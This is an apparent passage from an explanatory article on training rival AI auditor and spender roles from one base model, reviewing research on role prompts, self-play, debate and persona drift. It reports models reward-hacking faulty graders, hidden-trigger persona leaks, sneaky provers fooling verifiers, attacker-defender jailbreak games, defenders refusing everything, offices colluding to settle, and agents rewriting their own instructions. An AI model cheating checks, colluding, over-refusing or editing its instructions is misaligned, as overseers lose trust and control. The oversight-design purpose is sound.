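| Training | Goblins under the role prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No role prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
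| Role prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No role prompt, then role prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After training under the role prompt alone, the model almost never mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the same training followed the earlier stage, it raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. The effect was smaller when the two stages taught different behaviors. For instance, learning to mention goblins by default reduced the narrowness of later flattery training from 20.7 points to 7.4.

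The first stage also moved the role prompts closer to the default persona, which could explain the change. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to answer ordinary web text under the playful mentor's prompt just as it would with no prompt. When they later trained reward hacking under the mentor's prompt, it spread completely, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the distance deliberately.

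These results suggest that an agency should use the role prompts from the start, rather than teach its model general office work without them and split it into two offices afterwards. A commercial model will already have had a lot of training under its default persona, and the agency can't undo that.

### A penalty for changing the default persona

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, persona-preserving regularization, adds a penalty to training. While the model learns the auditor's examples under the auditor's prompt, the software also compares its replies with no role prompt to those of a frozen copy of the original. Training then minimises

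error on the auditor's examples + difference from the original with no role prompt.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probability to every possible reply and grows faster the further apart they are. Suppose the original would approve a certain payment 90% of the time. If the trained model would approve it 85% of the time with no role prompt, the penalty is about 0.01. At 50%, the penalty is about 0.37. Training can still change the default persona, but only where this greatly improves performance on the auditor's examples.

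Zhao and colleagues tried it under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a hard case because it is so close to the default. Each cell gives the rate under the training prompt, then the average under other prompts.

| Model and behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% |
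| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% |

In the first row, ordinary training produced a goblin rate of 56.0% under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points. With the penalty, the rate rose to 61.0% under the training prompt and fell to 4.5% under the others, so narrowness rose to 56.5 points. The model learned the habit at least as well and mostly kept it to one prompt. The penalty also worked under prompts that were not part of it, as we would expect if all these prompts draw on the same default persona. It worked less well against reward hacking in Llama, which still cheated in about a quarter of its answers under other prompts.

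Another experiment tested a trait closer to a value than goblins are. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each under an arbitrary prompt such as a session number, then asked it questions unrelated to finance. Without the penalty, it gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time under the session number and 48.8% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%, so the trait still spread to new subjects but rarely appeared under other prompts. The penalty could likewise keep an auditor's suspicion from spreading to the spender, though not to the auditor's own unrelated work.

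Training by reward gave a different result. Without the penalty, Qwen learned to exploit a faulty grader on coding problems, cheating in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% under any prompt, including the training prompt, and kept most of its improvement at solving the problems. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty stopped the model from trying the cheat often enough for the reward to reinforce it. That is useful against cheating, but if an agency rewards its auditor for something the default persona rarely does, the penalty might also prevent the auditor from learning it.

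Zhao and colleagues also did not train one model for two roles at once. Their penalty protects the default persona, and a spender with its own training would need protection too. The agency could train the spender first, freeze a copy, and then train the auditor with a penalty for departing from the copy's replies under the spender's prompt. The formula allows this, but they tested it only with the default prompt as the reference.

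### When the two prompts resemble each other

Narrowness is an average over many prompts, so it can hide a leak to one of them. Two role prompts could both be far from the default persona but close to each other, which is quite likely if the same official drafts both from one template.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found leaks of this sort in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, all under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time with the prompt and rarely or never without it. But "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made the model call itself Hitler, in up to 90% of answers in some runs and none in others. So did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training prompt.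 When they trained with a differently worded prompt, only prompts very similar to it had this effect.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports something similar for models trained to write insecure code under a prompt that described them as malicious. They behaved well by default, but the prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" both brought back some of the wider misconduct. Mentioning the subject seems to have been enough. A prompt about approving invoices and a prompt about questioning them could likewise each trigger the other office's habits. The agency should write the two prompts with as little shared wording as it can, and test each office for the other's traits. Results varied so much between runs of identical training that it would have to test the model it deploys.

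### Choosing an arrangement

Separate adapters avoid most of these problems. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) use one to build a reviewer into a model. The adapter stays off while the model answers and is turned on only to review the answer. Developers can therefore make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without changing the answers.

Separate adapters may also teach the two jobs better. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained one role to search for evidence and another to answer questions from it. A shared adapter did slightly better early on, perhaps because training on each role helped the other, but separate adapters overtook it and the gap kept growing. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate adapters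 in several kinds of team, including one in which an evaluator checked another agent's answers. Separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, although some later got worse.

Zeng and colleagues traced part of the shared model's slow learning to differences in reply length. Their training software averaged the error in each reply over its length, which gave roles with short replies a large share of the influence on the weights. An auditor that writes one-line verdicts could likewise dominate a spender that writes long orders. When they corrected the imbalance in one shared model, it learned almost as fast as the separate adapters and then declined, as they had. The roles in both studies worked towards a common goal, and none of the models had more than 8 billion weights, so neither study shows what would happen with opposed rewards or in a leading commercial model. Zhao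 and colleagues also used small models.

Still, an agency that can run two adapters should probably do so. Shared weights make sense mainly when the supplier will host only one trained version. The agency could then use role prompts far from the model's default persona, which cost nothing, but a natural auditor's prompt is unlikely to be far from it. Lu and colleagues found that the default persona lies close to evaluators and reviewers, so the auditor's training may be more likely to spread than the other office's. Casting the auditor as a homunculus might confine its training better, but would bring in whatever else the model associates with a homunculus. An ordinary prompt with the penalty seems safer. If the supplier doesn't let customers add a penalty, the agency can approximate it by mixing the original model's own replies, given with no role prompt, into the training examples. Zhao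 and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the penalty.

The drawback of successfully confining a behaviour to one prompt is that it disappears without that prompt. Goblins appeared in 63.8% of replies under their training prompt but in only 0.4% under others. An auditor confined this tightly would stop auditing if a software update dropped its prompt, and perhaps if somebody reworded it. The agency should therefore treat the prompt's exact wording as part of the trained model, and rerun a set of cases with known faults whenever the wording changes.

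## Rewarding the offices for opposing each other

Sellers whose prompts gave them competing goals still fixed prices, because higher prices could benefit all of them. An agency can rule out such bargains during training by making the game zero-sum. One side's reward is then always the negative of the other's, so no deal can raise both. Suppose the spender submits a batch of payments with a fault hidden in it. If the auditor finds the fault, the auditor scores +1 and the spender −1. If the fault gets through, the scores are reversed. Self-play, in which one model plays both sides, has produced some of the strongest programs for Go and chess.

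The scores exist only during training. After training, an auditor no longer earns points for finding faults and keeps only the habits that used to earn them. Opposed rewards therefore may or may not give the offices opposed interests that last beyond training.

### Debate between copies

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed zero-sum training as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs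 to know enough about travel to settle the last disputed point.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar will usually lose to an opponent of equal ability, and both agents do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to share weights, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. Sharing weights also gives each debater a better opponent whenever the model improves. They also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activity, which they expect would make deliberate lies trivial to discover.

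A shared base model mostly looks like a weakness in an audit, but it is an advantage in a debate. It helps only against lies, because neither copy will raise a fault that both overlook.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A program given six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the program chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. This supports the claim about lying, but it isn't evidence about training, because the debaters weren't trained and chose pixels by searching through possible moves.

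The full proposal doesn't require either agent to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both agents when both were honest, but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, and because the agents could collude on lies that sounded consistent.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises several. In 2022, debates between people failed to make judges with limited time more accurate. A 2023 study found that debate helped human judges more than a single adviser who was honest only half the time, and in 2024, training models purely to persuade helped both human judges and weaker models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed a theoretical assumption that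 the honest debater could do an unrealistic amount of computation. Research continues, including a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

### A separate average for each role

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One set of weights played both sides, and a role prompt specified which side it was on. The model received a score only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

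The training software can't simply raise the model's total score, because the two sides' scores always add up to zero. *GameSmith* (2026), a later self-play method, deals with this in the usual way, by treating each side in turn as the learner and the opponent's moves as fixed. But one side may still have an easier job, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the scores for each role in each game, and subtracts it before updating the weights:

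new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × latest score

adjusted score = latest score − average,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes.

If the spender wins 70% of audit games, its average score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and the auditor's is −0.4.

| Result | Spender's adjusted score | Auditor's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Spender wins | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
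| Auditor wins | −1 − 0.4 = −1.4 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |

With a separate average for each role, the auditor learns more from a rare win than the spender does from a routine one. A single average for both roles would be zero, so training would on average reinforce whatever the spender did by 0.4 and discourage whatever the auditor did by the same amount, just because the spender's job is easier. When Liu, Yu and colleagues left out the separate averages, their models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and wrote empty thoughts before each move.

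Adjusting scores by their averages doesn't help much if one side nearly always wins. If the spender wins 99% of games, a win counts for only 0.02 and the average size of an adjusted score falls from 0.84 to about 0.04, so neither office learns much. Software can also cancel the signal by accident. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that the model learns nothing from the game if the software scores the same text in both roles and pools the scores, because the two scores push the model equally towards and away from that text.

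Self-play also made the models better at tasks other than games. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of maths and reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, gained just 2 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues found habits in the models' reasoning useful in both games and maths, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

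### Games closer to auditing

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play for safety training. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender, which replies. A separate model judges whether the request and the reply were harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's score for each of these is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can also win by provoking a refusal of a harmless request. An audit game needs a similar rule, with faultless payments in every batch and a penalty for false alarms.

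Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the defender will be safe against every request if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. But this guarantee depends on the judging model being right, and it doesn't ensure that the defender is useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium, just as an auditor that blocks every payment never lets a fault through.

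The training reduced successful attacks by up to 95% on models that already had safety training, and attackers found more varied attacks when the defender kept learning than when it was fixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues adjusted the scores for each role separately, as the SPIRAL team did, and describe this as critical. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is a larger version, in which an attacker trains against a varied group of defenders. In the runs OpenAI used to study the training, the attacker started from a model trained only to be helpful and the defender from a smaller GPT-5 model, so these runs don't show what two copies of one model would do.

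The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues is closer to an audit, because the checker has to find errors in another model's work. A large model, the prover, solved school maths problems under one of two role prompts. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that did so. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifiers. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work.

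But the verifier did not become more robust when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Two offices built from one base model would resemble each other at least as closely. This seems to contradict the argument for evenly matched debaters, but a debater only has to refute a lie in front of a judge, while the verifier is itself the judge and has to spot the error without help. An auditor usually works more like the verifier, which is a reason to let it question the spender and have somebody else decide disputed cases.

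### Opposed updates to the same weights

When one model plays both offices, each game changes the same weights twice. Suppose a split purchase gets past the auditor. The spender's update makes splitting purchases more likely, and the auditor's makes it less likely to approve them. La Malfa and colleagues describe how these updates can interfere. Let g_A be the direction of change in the weights that would most improve the auditor's score against an unchanged spender, and g_S the direction that would most improve the spender's score against an unchanged auditor. A small training step of size η for the auditor then changes how well the spender plays by roughly

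η × (g_A · g_S).

The dot product g_A · g_S is positive if the directions roughly agree, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. If both have length 1 and the angle between them is 120 degrees, the product is −0.5, so each step that improves the auditor by η makes the spender worse by half as much. With separate weights, a step for the auditor doesn't change the spender's weights, and the offices affect each other only by making each other's games harder.

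La Malfa and colleagues argue that the interference leads to what they call self-consistency, in which the model stops attacking where it can already defend and so puts little pressure on itself. Part of this argument also applies to an attacker with its own weights, which would learn to drop attacks that fail, as we'd want. The objection to sharing weights depends on how strongly the updates conflict, and the role prompts might reduce that conflict by giving the model different contexts to learn in.

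To avoid the conflict, La Malfa and colleagues gave each role its own adapter. They compared this with the shared-weights method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues on three sizes of Qwen2.5. On one test of disguised harmful requests, the model with 3 billion weights gave harmful answers 28.2% of the time before training. Training with shared weights reduced this to 23.4%, and separate adapters to 12.2%. With 14 billion weights, shared training did slightly better, at 11.6% against 13.1%. They also set the two methods against each other at the two smaller sizes. Attackers with their own adapters succeeded in 17% and 18% of attempts against defenders trained with shared weights, while attackers trained with shared weights succeeded in only 6% against defenders with their own adapters.

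These results favour separation for small models, but the comparison changed both whether the roles shared weights and how many weights were trained. The shared method retrained all the weights, while the adapters added only a few per cent more, and the smallest model kept more of its reasoning ability with adapters. A single adapter shared by both roles would have been a cleaner comparison. Some adapter training runs also collapsed into strings of exclamation marks.

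The maths experiment may show a similar conflict. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because it shared weights with the sneaky one. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues later trained separate attacker and defender adapters for three other models, using multi-turn conversations (*Reflections and Fragments*, 2026). Both roles became stronger, even on attack objectives not used in training, so they evidently don't need shared weights to learn from each other.

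Separate weights helped even in the cooperative teams that Zeng and colleagues trained, but each agent's rewards also need to be adjusted against that agent's own average. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team of three agents with separate weights learned not to call its search agents and scored 28.0. Adjusting the rewards this way raised the score to 43.8.

For an audit office, the better reason for separate weights may be that the agency can discard one set. A zero-sum audit game rewards the spender for hiding faults, and in the insecure-code experiments, training on undisclosed faults made models broadly malicious. With separate adapters, the agency can train the auditor against a dishonest spender, then delete that spender and deploy an honest one. With shared weights, the auditor also keeps whatever the model learned about hiding faults.

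### Whether the opposition survives outside the game

Self-play trains an agent against versions of itself, and the skill often carries over to other opponents. The safety training made models more robust on 14 outside tests, and the maths verifiers also became harder for provers with separate weights to fool. But when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a negotiation game with methods like SPIRAL's in *Breaking the Impasse*, the model's self-play rewards kept rising while its win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell. The games had become so predictable that the model could learn little from them. Increasing the influence of rare results nearly doubled the average win rate against three outside models, from 16.8% to 32.4%.

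*Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* describes a similar result in an experiment that resembles an audit game. A model alternately planted bugs in programs and fixed them. It became better at fixing its own bugs but worse at fixing bugs from real software, because the bugs it planted became less realistic. The remedy was to mix in outside bugs, which in a second version of the paper, *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), come from both people and other models. The planter also received the highest reward for bugs that the fixer solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the game was no longer strictly zero-sum. An audit agency could likewise add faults from old cases, since a spender invented in training might commit frauds that no official would attempt.

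An auditor could beat new opponents and still have no interest in exposing faults. A chess player who practises alone plays both colours as hard as possible without wanting either to win. Similarly, a model trained in both roles with shared weights was rewarded for hiding faults as much as for finding them, and only the role prompt determines which it tries to do. The two debaters in Irving and colleagues' proposal also have the same aim, to win. So self-play with shared weights probably produces skill at both roles, while the opposition between them still depends on the prompt.

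The case for real opposition is stronger when each office has its own weights. Training never rewards the auditor's adapter for letting a fault through, and an auditor with a stern tone but lenient habits, like the manager in Project Vend, would keep losing. If desire is a disposition to act, an auditor that keeps exposing faults in unfamiliar cases wants them exposed, however it acquired the habit. Rewarded traits can also carry over to other situations, as they did when OpenAI rewarded good conduct in conversations about health and found improvements elsewhere. But OpenAI rewarded those traits directly, so the result may not hold for an auditor rewarded for winning a game.

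Inside the game, an auditor that wants to expose faults behaves the same as one that wants to win, because exposing faults is how the auditor wins. The two would behave differently if the auditor could win with a false accusation that the judge believed, or if it found a fault in work that nobody was scoring. If the agency asked for help drafting next year's purchasing rules, an auditor with an interest in exposing faults should favour rules that make faults easier to find, while one that is merely good at the game would have no reason to. The published results from SPIRAL, the safety training and the maths experiment don't settle this, because they mostly measure how well the models reason, resist attacks or judge solutions. We'd need a record of what separately trained rivals choose when no score depends on the choice.

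Zero-sum games also leave out settlements. In such a game, no deal can be better for both sides than playing on, so the agents never meet an offer that both would gain by accepting. In the negotiation game Wang and colleagues used, the players value resources differently, so a trade could make both richer. But the player who ends up richer wins, so a trade that helps both equally improves neither one's chances. The scoring doesn't count this shared gain, which would matter in a real office.

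Suppose two evenly matched offices dispute a payment, and each expects to score 0 on average if they contest it. The agency also wants cases closed quickly, so it gives each office 0.2 points for every case settled within a day. If the offices agree to decide the payment by a coin toss, each expects 0.2, and both do better by not investigating. A prompt that praises quick work might have the same effect on agents trained without the bonus. We couldn't tell from their record in self-play, because they never had such a choice there. The agency could add this choice to training by letting the spender make offers and counting an accepted offer as a loss for the auditor. That would teach the auditor to refuse the kinds of offers the game includes, but perhaps not others.

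The agency could also change how the spender wins. In a game modelled on debate, the spender would list the faults in its own payments, and the auditor would win only by finding one that the list left out. The spender would then do best by being honest, and the agency could put the same spender to work after training. But Irving and colleagues worry that once both agents in a debate have learned to be honest, they may forget how to point out lies, and one could then win for a while by lying again. An auditor that trains only against honest spenders could lose its skill at finding faults in the same way. Occasionally training it against dishonest spenders saved from earlier in training might prevent this, though Irving and colleagues warn that such a pool of opponents isn't guaranteed to work.

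## Keeping the difference over time

An auditor can start work with the right disposition and lose it later. As its exchanges with the spending office grow longer, its prompt gets buried in other text, though the prompt and the weights stay the same. The auditor may also edit the file that holds its instructions, which changes the prompt itself. Sooner or later somebody will retrain it on new purchasing rules, which changes its weights. Any of these could make the two offices alike again, and each calls for different precautions.

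### Drift from a role towards the default

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of persona drift in an arrangement much like the two offices. The researchers gave two copies of the chatbot LLaMA2-chat-70B different prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. The prompts came from a set of 100, such as an instruction to reply only in French, and each had its own test question and short scoring program. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the conversation, replaced the other copy's message with the test question, and scored the answer. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went by, and began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen. A spending agent that writes to an auditor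 every day might therefore make the auditor more like itself without trying to persuade it of anything.

Li and colleagues think the cause lies in attention, the process by which a model weighs all the earlier text when it picks each new word. The weights add up to 1, so weight given to later text leaves less for the prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-word prompt would receive half of it in a 400-word text and 5% in a 4,000-word text. Real attention is not even, but in one component of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one reply to the next, after the other party had spoken. This doesn't prove that fading attention causes drift, but a method that boosts attention to the prompt offered a better trade-off between stability and performance than two alternatives, which is some support for the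 idea.

These chatbots date from 2023, and because they were talking to each other, it is hard to separate the effect of a long conversation from the influence of the other copy. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using fixed lists of user messages. Seven newer models, including Gemini-2.5-flash, played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and a vampire, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip or baking shortbread. The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten different lengths and asked test questions at each cutoff.

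The models drifted from their characters in both kinds of conversation, and drifted further when they were doing tasks. Their answers to a personality test moved towards those the same model gave with no role, rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model with a role from the same model without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

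This is discouraging because an auditor spends almost all its time on tasks. The fading may also be hard to notice. Models playing a role followed general instructions less well than models without one, and in the interviews they improved as the role faded. A manager who checked only whether the auditor's reports were clear and complete might think it was getting better at the job. An auditor is much closer to the default persona than a fictional character is, so it has less to lose, but what it can lose is what the agency added.

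### Drift away from the default

An agent can also drift away from its default persona, towards characters that nobody assigned. Lu and colleagues built a measure of this called the Assistant Axis. For each of their 275 roles, they combined five role prompts with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model marked whether each reply really played the role, and the researchers averaged the internal activity behind the replies that did. Then they subtracted:

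Assistant Axis = average activity of the default persona − average activity over all fully played roles.

The result is an axis, a direction in the model's internal activity. Replies further along this axis are closer to the model's usual behavior. Lu and colleagues computed the axis separately for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To find out what causes drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no role prompt. Coding and writing conversations kept all three models near their default persona, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them well away from it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position relative to that persona, so the position seems to depend more on the latest message than on gradual drift. Requests for checklists, edits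 and technical explanations kept the models near the default, while emotional confessions and demands for self-reflection pushed them away. A spending agent's plea about a school with no heating might therefore cause an auditor to drift, while a missing receipt would not.

The same forces can pull a model out of an assigned role. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a broker of insider information. Its replies began far from the default and stayed there when it was asked about the broker's background, but requests for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, brought them back. Qwen had answered the earlier illegal requests in every run, but by the end it refused to help with a fake passport in half of them. That was welcome in a criminal role, but an auditor role could weaken in the same way, because most of the requests an auditor receives are for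 explanations.

Ordinary professional roles may barely move a model from its default persona. When Lu and colleagues assigned models 50 roles close to that default, such as lawyer and researcher, the models usually adopted the role but still described themselves as AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, called activation capping. Let h be the model's internal activity at some layer, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The software replaces h with

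h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the model's position h · v is 3, this adds 2 units along the axis and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at roughly the default persona's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that request a malicious persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. (Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%.)

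This cap is counterproductive for rival offices because it would hold both agents near the persona they share. An agency with access to the weights could instead compute an axis from the default persona to its own auditor and set a minimum along it. Lu and colleagues didn't try this, and none of their three models was a leading commercial one.

### Very long sessions

Fifteen turns is short for an agent that works all day. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used three real sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, each thousands of turns long. They took the text of a session up to a chosen point, added a personal question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and gave it to 23 models from ten organisations. Another model scored the answers from 0 (a personal claim with no hedging) to 3 (the usual manner of an AI assistant). For comparison, the researchers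 asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length.

In 17 of the 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points compared with the filler. One model's score dropped by a full point, and another model became slightly more assistant-like. Lu and colleagues found that their models stayed near the default while coding, but the two results may not conflict, because a model that says it likes Python has departed only slightly from the default. Ding and colleagues say that they measure a manner of speaking and not the persona underneath. The change was not always gradual. Among the Anthropic models they followed closely, some had changed by the first turn, others changed only after dozens of turns, and one never changed. Most of the models were also reading a session that a Claude model had written, so part of the effect may be imitation.

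When a session grows too long, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. In 20 comparisons of models before and after compaction, Ding and colleagues found that it did not reliably reset the agent, since the gap grew about as often as it shrank. A reminder of about 80 tokens (word fragments) worked much better. It restated the assistant's identity and gave one example of the right format, which brought nearly all the models back close to the top of the scale. It did the same for models that had not drifted, so it probably makes models more compliant in general.

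An audit office can likewise give each batch of invoices to a fresh copy of the auditor and repeat the role prompt at intervals within the batch. Ding and colleagues' reminder restored the default persona, whereas a role prompt has to work against it, so the office should check that repeating the prompt has the same effect. The office can also restrict messages between the agents to forms with an invoice number, a query and an answer. The auditor then has less of the spender's prose to imitate, and the agents can't hold all-night chats like those in Project Vend. None of these methods helps if the auditor never took on its role.

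Starting a fresh copy discards useful context. Ding and colleagues found that three models chose the details of their next action more accurately after reading a real Claude session than after a GPT session of equal length, so the text that causes drift can also help an agent continue its work. A copy that starts on Tuesday won't remember Monday's $9,500 payment, so the auditor needs notes that outlast each session. But an agent that can write notes to its successors may also be able to write them new instructions.

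### When agents rewrite their own instructions

Two studies from November 2026 looked at agents that can do this. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. Each agent kept its code and notes between sessions but no memory of the conversation. Its instruction file held a short statement of values, drawn from a psychological theory of what people care about. An agent given "openness" was told to prefer bold changes, for example, and one given "conservation" was told to reuse proven approaches. One control group had no values statement, and another had irrelevant text instead.

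In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every session, and the difference between the agents lasted. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, all ten openness agents ended with one broad approach and all ten conservation agents with another. Across six tasks, the programs started out similar and became less alike over the sessions. The agents began each session with the code from the previous one, so early choices could accumulate there. An auditor's checklists and search scripts might preserve its priorities in the same way. The experiment is the most encouraging evidence here that a prompted difference can last, though it concerns how agents write code, not whether they oppose each other.

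Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon problem but let the agents revise their values. In both versions, the openness group had the highest average score of the six groups and the conservation group had the lowest.

| Values at the start | Average score, statement fixed | Average score, agent could revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
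| Difference | 60,383 | 20,391 |

Self-revision therefore cut the spread between the groups about threefold. But the scores measure performance rather than values. Two agents can score similarly while pursuing different goals, and an agent can improve a statement by adding practical advice without changing what it favours. The result also comes from one task with ten runs per group. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become specific to the task, and they tended to be several times longer. That could still make an auditor worse at its job. If a sentence about exposing faults grew into forty rules about invoice formats, the auditor would have less to guide it when somebody found a new way to hide a payment.

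*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) examined which values models write into their own prompts. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4, started with an empty prompt and rewrote it repeatedly. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves in some runs, told them to make themselves happier in others, and left the goal open in the rest. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most of every model's runs. The models usually included these values in the first version, and GPT-4o kept them through a run of 101 versions.

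Two copies of one model resembled each other even more. Stroganov compared the value words in the final prompts on a scale from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical sets. Prompts by the same model scored 0.59 on average, and prompts by different models scored 0.48. He could still test five of the models, and each one's prompts were closer to the values it named when asked than to the values other models named. If two offices run by the same model wrote their own prompts, they would probably include much the same values.

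None of these models started with an assigned role, so the study can't show that rewriting erases one. It also records the text of the prompts, not how the models behave. When a judge compared answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, it had no reliable preference in any of the 20 cases. An agency wants both offices to be honest, so shared honesty is no loss, but the auditor's particular priorities also have to survive the editing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." That prompt contains no instruction to hold a payment until somebody has explained it.

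The obvious precaution is to let the agents write notes but not change their own instructions. Software can restore the role prompt from a protected copy before each session, as Liang and colleagues did, and a person can approve any changes the agent suggests. Somebody would also have to read the notes, since an agent can easily write an instruction such as "no need to ask this supplier for receipts" in a file meant only for facts.

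### Later training and elasticity

Agencies retrain models for ordinary reasons, such as a new tax code. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training undoes earlier fine-tuning much faster than it undoes what the model learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity, and define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can return it almost to its state before fine-tuning, using far less data than the fine-tuning used.

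Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next word probability p, a good code can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Learning to predict text is therefore the same as learning to compress it. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by favouring the largest body of text. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives its resources to the big city before the villages.

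Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset D₁, such as its pretraining text, and a small one D₂, such as the auditor's examples. Somebody then adds a third dataset that is much smaller than D₂. Under simplifying assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

(change in compression on D₂) ÷ (change in compression on D₁) ≈ (size of D₁) ÷ (size of D₂).

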